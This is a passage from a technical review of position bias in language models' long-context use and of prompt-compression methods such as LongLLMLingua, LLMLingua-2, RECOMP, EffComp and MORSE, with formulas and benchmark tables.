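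Salvatore and colleagues then tested whether attention sinks matter by disrupting the layers that contained strong ones. On free recall, accuracy fell most for the first item but also fell across the rest of the list. On the combined task, the GPT-2 networks' accuracy no longer followed a U-shape across positions. On running span, accuracy didn't change significantly. These results link sinks to the advantage of early items more directly than an attention plot could, but the method is blunt because disrupting a whole layer also removes everything else the layer does.

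The main doubt about this account is whether ordinary training text makes the same demands as these tasks. Salvatore and colleagues designed one task to favour the last seven items, so it was to be expected that the networks would show the same bias. They also found a U-shape on a task closer to ordinary language modelling, filling blanks in a sequence of symbols, but again only when they mixed questions about any part of the sequence with questions concentrated near the end.

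The small networks that Wu and colleagues trained give some independent support. Networks with a position encoding had a U-shaped curve when the correct item was always first or last in training, but not when it was equally likely to be anywhere. Chowdhury's untrained network also had a U-shape, which seems to contradict this, but Chowdhury measured influence, while the other two studies measured correct answers. The most likely explanation is that the architecture creates a position bias, which training either reinforces or cancels. Cancelling would also explain why recent models with the same basic design have such small gaps.

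### From tokens to passages

Explanations based on single tokens may not apply to passages of a hundred words. In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured attention to whole passages by averaging, for ten models, the attention from the question's tokens to each retrieved passage. Passages at the start and end of the set received the most attention, and those in the middle received the least.

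Yi and colleagues then removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so that the passages ran together. The U-shape in attention disappeared. It should have survived if it depended only on distance from the question or from the start of the prompt, because the text was still in the same places. They conclude that models recognise a set of separate items and attend most to the first and last. But the change also made the text harder to process, so the missing punctuation may have altered the pattern.

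A related effect appeared in Chowdhury's trained Qwen2 model, where influence spiked at the joins between 300-token excerpts from different documents, even with no separators. The untrained version had no such spikes, so the model must have learned to detect the joins. It did this from the change in content alone, which suggests that explicit labels aren't always needed.

The position signal seems to arise early in the network. Yi and colleagues reordered five retrieved passages by a single layer's attention pattern, and accuracy was highest when they used the shallowest layers. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, appear to disagree. They estimated how much each position contributed, at each layer, to predicting the next word in four models, including Llama-3-8B. In early layers, the last fifth of the positions contributed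 about 30 to 40%, compared with 20% under an even spread. This share rose with depth until nearly all of the contribution came from the final word. The contribution of the first fifth peaked early and then declined.

A transformer computes its prediction from the last token's vector, so by the final layer no other position can contribute. The rising share therefore partly shows that earlier layers have already moved information from the rest of the text into that vector. It isn't good evidence that the model ignores the text that information came from, or that deeper layers give more weight to recent text, which would be the reverse of what the causal-mask theorem implies.

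Two other findings hold up better. The profiles were almost identical for natural and scrambled text (correlation above 0.99), so they don't depend on meaning. The dip in the middle also became deeper when Rahimi and colleagues lengthened the window from 10 words to 50, which is still only about half a typical retrieved passage.

### Does low attention explain the errors?

Low attention to a passage explains a wrong answer only if attention determines what the model uses. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle: Calibrating Positional Attention Bias Improves Long Context Utilization*, examined questions that Vicuna-7B-16k answered wrongly when the gold passage was tenth of twenty. Average attention was highest for passages near the beginning and end, even after they shuffled the passages. For each question, they identified the passage whose wording was closest to the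 model's answer. That passage was among the ten with the most attention in 526 of 712 cases (74%).

That is a clear association, but the first passage may get the most attention and also influence the answer most because of its position, without the attention causing the influence. The same objection applies to an experiment in which Yi and colleagues gave models two gold passages and one irrelevant one in all six possible orders. Accuracy was higher in the orders where the gold passages got more attention than the irrelevant one. But attention changed only because the order did, so the effect of attention can't be separated from other effects of order.

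A model that pays little attention to a passage may still have located it. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the last token's vector at each layer of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and a Gemma model. Each probe had to predict which of 30 passages held the answer, or which of 100 key-value pairs matched the question. The best probe was more accurate than the model's own answers at every position tested. On the key-value task it was nearly perfect, even where the model answered wrongly.

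So information about the gold passage's location had reached the last token, and the model still didn't produce the answer. This comparison is a little uneven, because naming a passage's number is easier than answering a question from its text. The timing is more informative, because probes needed more layers to locate a passage in the middle, and the later the layer at which they did best, the less accurate the model's answers were. Perhaps information from the middle arrives too late for the remaining layers to make full use of it, though the evidence for this is also only a correlation.

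Averaging attention over all heads may also hide the heads that matter most. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) attributes copying from the context to a small set of "retrieval heads", which stay the same when developers train a base model further. If those heads attend to the gold passage, low average attention to it matters much less.

Changing attention directly is a stronger test than any of these. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the scores of function words, such as "of" and "the", and of punctuation, in every layer and head. At a distance of five tokens, this raised the attention on them by 16 to 24%. Predictions barely changed in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, possibly got worse in Llama-3.2-3B, and changed in both directions in a fourth model, with no net gain. The experiment shows that more attention doesn't always mean more use. But it is weak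 evidence about retrieved passages, because function words seldom contain an answer, the longest distances were under 100 tokens, and the tests on the two Llama models used only two random samples each.

Other interventions did change behaviour. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the output independent of passage order by letting passages attend to each other in both directions and ignoring their order in the prompt. This suggests that both the attention mask and the positions matter, but the method changes them together, so it can't separate their effects. Hsieh and colleagues subtracted the part of attention that depends only on position, and accuracy rose by up to 15 points. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) reports that rescaling one number in Vicuna-7B's internal vectors changed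 both its attention pattern and its accuracy at looking up keys.

An experiment on a different task gives some idea of how much of the position effect is due to attention. In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024), Llama and GPT-J classified texts after being shown a few labelled examples, and their accuracy varied with the order of the examples. Removing the positional term from the attention scores of the heads that drew on those examples reduced the variation in all ten combinations of model and dataset. For Llama on SST2, a set of film reviews, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.18, so more than half remained.

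## Prompt compression with LongLLMLingua

A developer who uses a model through a company's API cannot adjust its attention or edit its internal vectors, but can change the text it receives. Prompt compression deletes or rewrites part of the context before the model processes it. The compression ratio is the original length divided by the compressed length, so 4x leaves a quarter of the tokens. Researchers at Microsoft designed LongLLMLingua to cut costs and to reduce the harm from distracting text and badly placed answers. It drops passages, deletes tokens, reorders the rest and repairs the model's answer, so a gain in accuracy can come from any of these steps.

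### LLMLingua

LongLLMLingua extends the method from *LLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu et al., 2023). A small language model, such as the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, computes how predictable each token of the prompt is, and the compressor deletes the most predictable ones.

LLMLingua divides a prompt into instructions, worked examples and a question. It keeps about 85% of the instructions and 90% of the question, and makes most of its cuts in the examples. It ranks whole examples by perplexity and keeps the highest-perplexity ones until they fill about twice the target length. It then splits the remaining text into segments of 100 tokens and deletes the most predictable tokens in each. A small language model scores each segment using the compressed version of the earlier segments as context, because deleting earlier text changes which tokens are predictable. For example, "Prize" is easy to predict after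 "Nobel", but not if the compressor has already deleted "Nobel".

This worked well on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 78.9% of them with the full prompt of 2,366 tokens, 77.3% with the prompt compressed to 117 tokens, and 48.8% with no worked examples. The worked examples in such a prompt all illustrate the same way of reasoning, so the compressor can remove most of their words while keeping the question almost whole. Scoring all the tokens in one pass instead of segment by segment lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 72.9% at 5x compression.

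Retrieved passages are harder to compress. Perhaps one in twenty matters, and which one depends on the question, but LLMLingua ignores the question when it scores the passages. It keeps a sum of money or an unusual name in an irrelevant passage because the small model predicts such details poorly, but it may drop a plainly worded sentence that contains the answer.

### How LongLLMLingua uses the question

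Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LongLLMLingua*, made both stages of the compression depend on the question. Their small model was Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The first step scores each passage by how well it predicts the question. The small model receives one passage, followed by the question and a fixed sentence: "We can get the answer to this question in the given documents". If $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the tokens of the question and that sentence, the score of passage k is

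$$r_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid \text{passage } k)$$

Jiang and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign, which would make lower scores better, but they describe keeping the passages with higher scores, so this report omits the sign. Suppose that for "who got the first nobel prize in physics" the small model gives the tokens a typical probability of 0.20 after the list of laureates, 0.12 after the passage on Goeppert Mayer and 0.04 after the one on Norwegian Americans. (These numbers, like those in the next example, are invented.) The scores are the logarithms of these probabilities, −1.61, −2.12 and −3.22. With room for two passages, the compressor drops the one on Norwegian Americans.

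The opposite calculation, the probability of the passage given the question, works much worse because most of what makes a passage predictable or surprising has nothing to do with the question. The fixed sentence is meant to tie the question more closely to the passage, since a small model may otherwise make things up.

The second step scores the tokens in the passages that remain. Jiang and colleagues call the score contrastive perplexity. It is the perplexity of a token without the question minus its perplexity with the question placed in front:

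$$s_i = \text{perplexity}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \text{perplexity}(x_i \mid \text{question}, x_{<i})$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for the text before token i. In practice the calculation uses logarithms, which turns the difference into

$$s_i = \log \frac{p(x_i \mid \text{question}, x_{<i})}{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}$$

A token scores high if knowing the question makes the token much easier to predict. By Bayes' rule, the same ratio measures how much the token raises the probability of the question, so both steps use the same idea of relevance.

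The table scores each word except the last in the passage "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen received 150,782 kronor", counting each word as one token. It compares LLMLingua's measure, the surprise $-\ln p$ computed without the question, with the contrastive score.

| Word | Probability without the question | Probability with it | Surprise | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm | 0.01 | 0.20 | 4.61 | 3.00 |
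| Conrad | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Röntgen | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| received | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 150,782 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.00 |

With a budget of two words, LLMLingua keeps "Wilhelm" and "150,782", while LongLLMLingua keeps "Wilhelm" and "Röntgen". Putting the question in front and then selecting words by ordinary surprise would be worse than either method. The question makes "Wilhelm" easier to predict, which lowers its surprise to 1.61, so the compressor would keep "received" and "150,782" and delete the answer.

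In the third step, better passages get a larger share of the tokens. If K passages remain and $I_k$ is a passage's rank, starting from 0 for the best, the share of its tokens that survives is

$$\tau_k = \tau + 0.3\left(1 - \frac{2 I_k}{K}\right)$$

where τ is the basic share for all passages, and the result is capped between 0 and 1. With ten passages and a basic share of 0.5, the best passage keeps 80% of its tokens, the sixth 50% and the last 26%.

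The compressor then sorts the passages by score, best first. Jiang (2023), in a blog post also titled *LongLLMLingua*, reports that this worked better than spreading the best passages over both ends of the context.

The last step repairs the answer after the large model has written it. In the example, the compressed passage contains "Wilhelm Röntgen", and the model would probably copy that. The program looks for the longest pieces of the answer that appear in the compressed prompt. It replaces each piece with the shortest stretch of the original prompt that contains the same tokens in the same order. The answer becomes "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen".

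Jiang and colleagues show a similar result with the real passages at 30x compression. When they scored tokens without the question, only "gen" remained of the name, and GPT-3.5-Turbo replied that the search results didn't contain the answer. With contrastive scoring, the prompt contained "Wilhelmrad", which the model gave as its answer, and the last step restored the full name.

### Twenty passages

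Shortening a prompt nearly always saves tokens, but it improves the answers only if the small model identifies the text needed to answer the question and the large model can use that text with words missing. The large model must also do worse with the full context than with the selected part, since otherwise there is no lost accuracy to recover.

Jiang and colleagues tested LongLLMLingua on Liu and colleagues' 2,655 questions, each with twenty passages, using the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Compression of about 4x cut the average prompt from 2,946 tokens to 748. The table shows accuracy in percent by the original position of the gold passage. The last column shows accuracy after sorting the passages, which is the same wherever the gold passage started. All methods below the first row compress the prompt by about 4x.

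| Prompt | Tokens | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2,946 | 75.7 | 57.3 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 63.1 | – |
| LongLLMLingua | 748 | 75.0 | 71.8 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 74.7 | 75.5 |
| Whole passages only, ranked by $r_k$ | 807 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 68.7 | 68.5 | 71.5 |
| Whole passages only, ranked by BM25 | 798 | 40.6 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 37.4 | 36.6 | 36.3 |
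| LLMLingua | 775 | 25.5 | 27.5 | 23.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 | 27.0 |

The uncompressed scores reproduce the U-shaped curve of the original experiment to within 0.3 points. Compression nearly flattens the curve, reducing the gap between the best and worst positions from 21.6 points to 3.8.

Even at 2x compression, LLMLingua scored at most 42.3%, far below the 56.1% that GPT-3.5-Turbo scored with no passages. Compression had probably deleted many of the answers, and the prompt discouraged the model from using its memory. LLMLingua assumes that a model can do without predictable tokens, which held for worked examples in arithmetic but failed badly here.

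BM25 also fell below 56.1%, because it often dropped the gold passage. Ranking passages by how well they predict the question was 31.1 points better than BM25 with the gold passage tenth, and 3.9 points better than ranking them with OpenAI's embedding model (65.4%). The evidence is therefore strong that a small model can find the right text for factual questions with one gold passage. But the method doesn't need a special score for this, since Jiang notes that bge-rerank-large, an ordinary reranker (a model that takes a question and a passage together and scores their relevance), ranked the gold passage high nearly as well as $r_k$ did.

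### Taking the 21.4% apart

Accounts of LongLLMLingua usually quote an improvement of 21.4%. This figure is the difference in percentage points between the score after compression and sorting (75.5) and the uncompressed score with the gold passage in tenth position (54.1). The relative gain is about 40%.

An earlier abstract of *LongLLMLingua* gave the improvement as 17.1%, which is the gain without sorting (71.2 minus 54.1). Sorting added the other 4.3 points. Dropping whole passages reaches 69.3% on its own, which accounts for 15.2 of the 17.1 points. The remaining 1.9 came from deleting tokens, along with the unequal budgets and the repair of names that go with it. These steps helped somewhat more at other positions, so their average gain over all five was 3.1 points, or 4.0 when both versions sorted their passages.

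The measured gain depends as much on where the gold passage sits as on the method's steps. Of the five positions tested, tenth place was the worst for the uncompressed prompt. Averaged over all five, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 61.1% uncompressed, and compression raised that by 11.7 points without sorting and 14.4 with it. With the gold passage first, compression gave no gain, as accuracy was 75.7% before it and 75.0% after, or 75.5% with sorting. Real retrievers usually try to put the best passage first, and the more often they succeed, the less a developer gains from this method.

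Removing three quarters of the text around a well-placed passage therefore did not improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured 88.3% with the gold passage alone, so the other nineteen passages lowered accuracy by about 13 points even when the gold passage came first, and compression recovered none of that loss. This is probably because the passages that survive compression are the ones most like the question, and because compression sometimes drops or damages the gold passage, which offsets the gain from removing the others.

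Compression and sorting brought GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy at bad positions up to its accuracy at the best one. Sorting the full passages by $r_k$ without compressing them is simpler and might do the same, but Jiang and colleagues give no score for that. If $r_k$ usually puts the gold passage first, sorting alone could have come close to 75.7%, and most of the 21.4-point gain would then be due to order. Without that score, we can't tell how many of those points require a shorter prompt.

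The results for LongChat-13B, the second model tested, give some reason to suspect that order matters more than the GPT-3.5-Turbo figures suggest. With the gold passage tenth, LongChat-13B's score rose from 55.3% to 59.3% with compression alone and to 66.7% with sorting added, so 7.4 of the 11.4 points gained came from sorting. The final score was still below the 68.6% it reached with the uncompressed prompt and the gold passage first.

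### What each step contributes

Jiang and colleagues also removed or replaced the steps one at a time. The table gives the results on three tests, all with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The first is the twenty-passage test at 2x compression, with the gold passage tenth and no sorting. The second is LongBench, a set of 16 long-text tasks in English, with prompts cut from about 10,300 tokens to fewer than 2,000. The third is the multi-hop dataset MuSiQue at about 2x compression, scored by F1, which measures the word overlap between the answer and the correct one.

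| Version | Twenty passages | LongBench | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 54.1 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| Full method | 70.8 | 48.3 | 51.2 |
| Passages ranked without the question | 39.7 | 37.4 | 43.2 |
| Passages ranked by probability given the question | 53.4 | 30.6 | 44.0 |
| Tokens scored without the question | 68.9 | 44.2 | 48.4 |
| Same token budget for every passage | 68.7 | 45.7 | 48.2 |
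| No repair of names | 69.4 | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| GPT-2 as the small model | 70.1 | 43.0 | 48.4 |

Ranking the passages by their relevance to the question matters most by a wide margin. Without it, LongLLMLingua scores below the uncompressed prompt on all three tests. On the twenty-passage test, removing any other single step lowers the score by at most 2.1 points. Removing the fixed sentence after the question lowered it by only 0.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 2,655 questions.

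Deleting tokens looks more useful on the other two tests. Without the contrastive score, the LongBench result falls by 4.1 points, almost back to the uncompressed 44.0. On MuSiQue, dropping whole passages gave 46.3, barely above the uncompressed 45.8, while the full method reached 51.2. The second passage that a multi-hop question needs may share little with the question, so it tends to rank low. A compressor is more likely to include that passage if it keeps parts of many passages than if it keeps a few whole. This is a guess, but it would explain why the finer steps matter so little when a single passage holds the answer.

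The compression model can be very small when the matching is easy. On the twenty passages, GPT-2 scored only 0.7 points lower than Llama-2. On LongBench, it scored one point lower than no compression, so Jiang and colleagues are generous in describing its results there as close to or slightly better than those of the original prompt.

The gain from sorting also depends on the test. Sorting added 5.4 points on the twenty-passage test at 2x compression, 2.0 on MuSiQue and 0.3 on LongBench. The twenty-passage test was built to measure position effects, so sorting had much more to correct there than on the other two, which were chosen for other reasons.

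### Longer documents

On LongBench with a looser limit of 3,000 tokens, LongLLMLingua averaged 48.8 with 3,283 tokens, against 44.0 for the full prompts. The average mixes several measures, such as accuracy, F1 and the word overlap between summaries, so 4.8 points has no simple meaning. The gain is also uneven:

| Type of task | Uncompressed | LongLLMLingua |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on one document | 39.7 | 40.7 |
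| Questions on several documents | 38.7 | 46.2 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Learning from examples | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| Synthetic search tasks | 37.8 | 53.0 |
| Code completion | 54.2 | 55.2 |

Multi-document question answering and synthetic tasks, which both reward picking out a small part of the text, account for more than three quarters of the total gain. On summarization, where most of the text matters, scores hardly changed, though prompts with a third of the tokens scored as well as the full prompts. Dropping whole passages by $r_k$ gave an average score of 46.5, which achieves about half of the gain.

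The gains also varied on other benchmarks. On the parts of LooGLE that need evidence from across a long document, compressing prompts from about 30,500 tokens to 3,100 raised the score from 22.6 to 32.1. On ZeroSCROLLS, a mix of summaries, questions and ordering tasks, the score went from 32.5 to 33.0, so compression saved tokens without noticeably improving the answers.

These results support the idea that long contexts made GPT-3.5-Turbo less accurate on some tasks, and that a selected part of the context can work better than the whole. They carry over less well to other set-ups. Li, Lan and colleagues (2024) ran LongLLMLingua on LongBench for *PCToolkit*, a software package that collects compressors. It averaged 47 at about 3x compression and 43 at 5x, which were 2 and 5 points below the published scores. The 5x score was also below the 44.0 that Jiang and colleagues report for uncompressed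 prompts. On questions about several documents, it scored 39 at both ratios, the same as without compression. Li, Lan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to GPT-3.5-Turbo's chat mode, which they had to use because OpenAI had withdrawn the completion mode used in the original runs. That explanation is plausible, but it would mean that the choice of mode changed the scores by about as much as compression did.

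Independent evidence is less favorable to deleting tokens. In *Characterizing Prompt Compression Methods for Long Context Inference*, Jha, Erdogan and colleagues (2024) ran the same version of GPT-3.5-Turbo on nine LongBench datasets and found that whole chunks chosen by a reranker usually beat LongLLMLingua. However, they used GPT-2 as LongLLMLingua's small model, and Jiang and colleagues had already found GPT-2 weaker on this benchmark.

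### Reading damaged text

A compressed prompt is ungrammatical, and whether a model can use it depends on which parts are damaged. At 4x compression, one of Jiang and colleagues' examples contains fragments such as "Holly Willough from 26 to 2011" and "air in 209". The question was when the show *Dancing on Ice* would be on television. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered "209", and the repair step corrected this to 2019.

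The same prompt shows a type of damage that is harder to notice. The original says that a broadcaster confirmed the new series on 25 January 2018, but the compressed version gives 2 January 2018, which is a valid date but the wrong one. If the model copies the date into its answer, the repair step can find the original and restore it. If the question is whether the announcement came before 10 January, the model would wrongly answer yes, and the answer would contain no date to repair. Benchmarks in which the answer is a copied name or number are therefore the most favourable case for this method. Compression is likely to do more harm on questions that involve comparing dates, adding amounts or checking conditions.

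Models differ in how well they can read compressed text. In their work on LLMLingua, Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 could often reconstruct the original prompt from the compressed one, while GPT-3.5-Turbo struggled. Stronger models may therefore tolerate heavier compression, but they may also need it less, since the accuracy of recent models tends to depend much less on where the relevant text appears.

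### Time, cost and repeated questions

In Jiang and colleagues' runs, answering a twenty-passage question took 4.1 seconds uncompressed and 2.1 seconds with 4x compression, including the time spent compressing. The LongBench prompts took 15.6 seconds uncompressed, 10.0 seconds when compressed to 3,283 tokens, and 6.1 seconds when compressed to 1,822. The API charge for 1,000 twenty-passage questions fell from $4.60 to $1.30, and for 1,000 LongBench questions from $31.50 to $3.00. These charges exclude the cost of the GPU that runs the small model used for compression.

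How much computation compression saves depends on the sizes of the two models. For LLMLingua, Jiang and colleagues assume a large model with 175 billion parameters and a small one with 7 billion, so that a token costs the small model 1/25 as much. At 5x, the small model processes the full text once and shorter versions of it again, which comes to 1.6 times the original length. The total, as a share of the uncompressed cost, is

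$$\frac{1.6}{25} + \frac{1}{5} = 0.264$$

LongLLMLingua roughly doubles the small model's work because it has to score the text with and without the question. This raises the first term, which represents that work, to 0.128 and the total to about 0.33, so compression still saves two thirds of the computation. If the large model has 70 billion parameters, however, the total is 0.52, and the compressor accounts for about 60% of it.

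Later tests have cast doubt on the measured speed-ups. In *Prompt Compression in the Wild*, Kummer, Jurkschat and colleagues (2026) timed the LLMLingua family in more than 30,000 runs, but left LongLLMLingua out of the detailed comparison because its results largely followed LLMLingua's. On a data-center GPU, LLMLingua took up to 21 seconds to compress a 48,000-token prompt. Compression sped up the whole process by at most 18%, and only when prompt length, compression ratio and hardware were well matched. On the APIs of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, they found no reliable speed-up, and compression often more than doubled the time for long prompts. They attribute this to how efficiently commercial services already process long inputs. On an API, compression is more dependable for saving money than for saving time.

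Both savings shrink when people ask several questions about the same text. Many services can cache the computation for a text they have already processed and reuse it for the next question. LongLLMLingua produces a different prompt for each question, so the small model has to compress the text again each time and the service can't reuse its earlier computation. Jiang and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest compressing for a type of task instead of a single question, so that the result can be stored.

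The other limitation they name is with questions whose link to the relevant text is subtle. All selection depends on how much easier a passage makes the question to predict. A question about whether anything in a contract should worry the client shares almost no words with the relevant clause, unlike "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics", which shares most of its words with the sentence that answers it.

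## Later compressors and passage selection

LongLLMLingua relies on a 7-billion-parameter compressor and passes damaged text to the reading model, which answers the question. Later compressors mostly use smaller models trained for the job. Some still delete words, while others keep whole sentences or write a summary. A separate group of methods leaves the passages intact and chooses how many to pass on.

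### Deleting words with a trained classifier

Perplexity measures how predictable a word is, which is only a rough guide to whether a reader can do without it. In *LLMLingua-2*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model on examples of good deletions. They had GPT-4 shorten transcripts from MeetingBank, a collection of public meetings, by removing unimportant words without changing or reordering the rest. GPT-4 cut long texts too heavily, so they gave it chunks of at most 512 tokens. A program then labelled each word of the original as kept or deleted. Pan and colleagues discarded the 5% of examples in which GPT-4 had added the most new words, and the 10% in which the labels matched the shortened text worst.

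They trained an encoder, a transformer without a causal mask, to predict the labels, so its decision about a word can depend on the text that follows the word. This isn't possible in LLMLingua. To compress a prompt to a third of its length, the program keeps the third of the words that the encoder rates most likely to be worth keeping, in their original order.

On questions about meeting transcripts, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 86.9% with LLMLingua-2 at 3.1x compression, 67.5% with LLMLingua at 2.5x, and 87.8% with the full 3,003 tokens. LLMLingua-2 had been trained on the same kind of text, however. *EFFCOMP* (Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2026) later tested it on Wikipedia passages, with Google's Gemma-2-9B answering from 30 retrieved passages per question. At 5.3x compression, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 30.1% to 23.8%.

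LLMLingua-2 compresses a document without using the question, so the same compressed text can be used for every question about that document. But because the questions aren't known in advance, compression may remove details they need. In one of Pan and colleagues' illustrations, a city manager recommends three resolutions, the first of which is to join the Victory Pace program. The compressed text still mentions three resolutions but lists only two, omitting the one about Victory Pace.

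### Keeping sentences or writing a summary

In *RECOMP*, Xu, Shi and Choi (2023) built two compressors that use the question. One turns the question and each retrieved sentence into vectors and keeps the sentences whose vectors have the highest inner product with the question's. To train it, they gave the reading model one sentence at a time. They used the sentence that best led the model to the right answer as the positive example, and up to five sentences that looked relevant but helped less as negatives.

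The other compressor, a 775-million-parameter model trained on summaries by GPT-3.5, summarizes the top five passages. If a summary made the reading model's output worse than it was with no passages, Xu and colleagues replaced that summary with an empty string in the training data. The compressor can therefore learn to output nothing when retrieval doesn't help.

With Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, as the reader, their best compressor kept 5 to 10% of the tokens and lost less than a tenth of the accuracy, so a score of 50% would stay above 45%. In a separate test of how well GPT-2 predicts Wikipedia text, perplexity (lower is better) was 37.8 without passages, 35.5 with five passages (512 tokens) and 33.6 with a 15-token summary of them. The top passage alone, uncompressed, gave a lower perplexity than the summary, 32.9, but used 141 tokens.

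EffComp, the compressor that Tungsununtham and colleagues propose, learns from the usefulness of whole selections of sentences, rather than of single sentences as RECOMP does. A reranker first cuts 30 passages to 10. A small encoder then processes the question and all the sentences in those 10 passages together and marks each sentence as kept or dropped, so it can drop a useful sentence that repeats another.

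Training starts by teaching the encoder to keep sentences that contain the answer. This misses the linking sentences that multi-hop questions need, so a second phase tries several selections per question and rewards each one by the result. If τ is the share of tokens kept and α sets the importance of accuracy, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \alpha + (1-\alpha)(1-\tau) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -(1-\alpha)(1-\tau) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

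With α at 0.8, a correct answer scores 0.98 if the selection kept 10% of the tokens and 0.90 if it kept half. A wrong answer scores −0.18 and −0.10 respectively. Training therefore favours the shortest successful selection when some attempts succeed, and the longest selection when all fail. Tungsununtham and colleagues left out questions that the reading model could answer without passages, because these would teach the encoder to delete everything. On HotpotQA, the encoder kept 75.8% of the supporting sentences after the first phase alone and 91.1% after both.

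The table gives accuracy in percent on HotpotQA with 30 retrieved passages. Gemma-2-9B answered the full test set, while the two commercial models answered the first 500 questions, so the compression ratios differ slightly between columns.

| Context | Ratio | Gemma-2-9B | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 passages | 1x | 34.6 | 35.8 | 28.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 5.4x | 25.0 | 30.4 | 40.2 |
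| LongLLMLingua | 5.1x | 31.8 | 35.8 | 43.6 |
| RECOMP, sentences | about 29x | 25.6 | 28.6 | 36.8 |
| RECOMP, summary | over 130x | 27.9 | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| EffComp with reranker | about 40x | 36.3 | 35.0 | 45.0 |

EffComp shortens the context about 40x without a clear loss of accuracy on HotpotQA, the dataset that supplied its training questions. RECOMP's summaries are shorter still, but they lower accuracy by about 7 points for both Gemma and GPT-4o mini. On 2WikiMultihopQA, EffComp lowered Gemma's accuracy from 29.1% to 25.0% at 19x. The sentence selector itself adds little accuracy. When Gemma received the reranker's top 10 passages whole, at 3x compression, it scored within 1.2 points of its EffComp results on all four datasets. The selector's main effect is to raise compression from 3x to between 14x and 50x.

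Claude's column may overstate how much compression raises accuracy. Claude did worse than the much smaller Gemma when given all the passages, and it improved with every compressor, including those that hurt the other two models. Thirty passages come to only about 4,500 tokens, which a model of its generation should handle easily. Refusals are a more likely cause than distraction, since Claude models often declined to answer in Chroma's tests and this test counts a refusal as wrong. If refusals are the cause, a prompt that let Claude fall back on its memory might remove much of the gain.

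### The order in which a compressor scores passages

RECOMP scores each sentence separately, so two passages that state the same fact can both take up part of the token budget. A compressor can avoid this by scoring each sentence given the text before it, as LongLLMLingua does with tokens inside a passage. The scores then depend on the order of the passages, and *MORSE* (Wan, Lai et al., 2026) found that this order can determine whether the compressed text keeps the answer.

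The score is again the logarithm of how much more likely the text becomes once the question is known. Suppose a weak passage contains a fact S, and the gold passage contains both S and the answer T. If the weak passage comes first, S is already predictable by the time the compressor reaches the gold passage, so only T adds to the gold passage's score. In one HotpotQA example, the sentence with the answer ("March and April") scored 0.45, ranked 32nd and was dropped at every compression ratio. After Wan and colleagues swapped the two passages, it scored 9.04, ranked second and was kept even at 16x compression. Across 399 such pairs, putting the gold passage first saved 170 supporting sentences at 4x compression and lost 16.

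MORSE first orders the passages by how well each one predicts the question, as LongLLMLingua does. It also draws four random orders, compresses the passages in all five orders, and keeps the output that best predicts the question. The table shows the percentage of 500 HotpotQA questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered exactly right. A model with half a billion parameters did the scoring.

| Ratio | Original order | Best passage first | MORSE |
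|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 43.4 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| 8x | 39.4 | 43.6 | 46.0 |
| 16x | 31.8 | 37.0 | 39.4 |

Sorting provides most of the gain. The search over five orders adds 0.9 to 2.4 points and raises the compression time from 0.21 to 1.89 seconds per question, even with five GPUs in parallel. The orders were compared at the same compression ratio, so these scores don't show whether compression beats the full text.

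Wan and colleagues also separated the order used for compression from the order in which the reading model received the compressed text. Changing only the compression order raised the average F1 score by 5.4 points, while changing only the reading order raised it by 0.05. They suggest that some of the benefit of sorting in methods like LongLLMLingua comes from which text survives compression, not only from where that text appears in the prompt. The contexts in this test were short, with 10 or 20 passages before compression, which leaves little room for a position effect.

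### How good a compressor could be

All these methods compete with one another, which leaves open how far they are from the best possible result. Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, borrowed a tool from information theory to answer this. Their distortion-rate function D*(R) is the lowest average error that any compressor can reach for a given reading model if it keeps, on average, at most a share R of each prompt. For a prompt x and a shortened version m, let d(x, m) be the error of the answer and r(x, m) the share of tokens kept. Then

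$$D^*(R) = \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \sum_x P(x)\, \min_m \big[\, d(x,m) + \lambda\, r(x,m) \,\big] - \lambda R \right\}$$

Here λ sets the penalty for length. For each value of λ, each prompt is assigned the version with the lowest sum of error and length penalty, and the λ that gives the highest total yields the limit.

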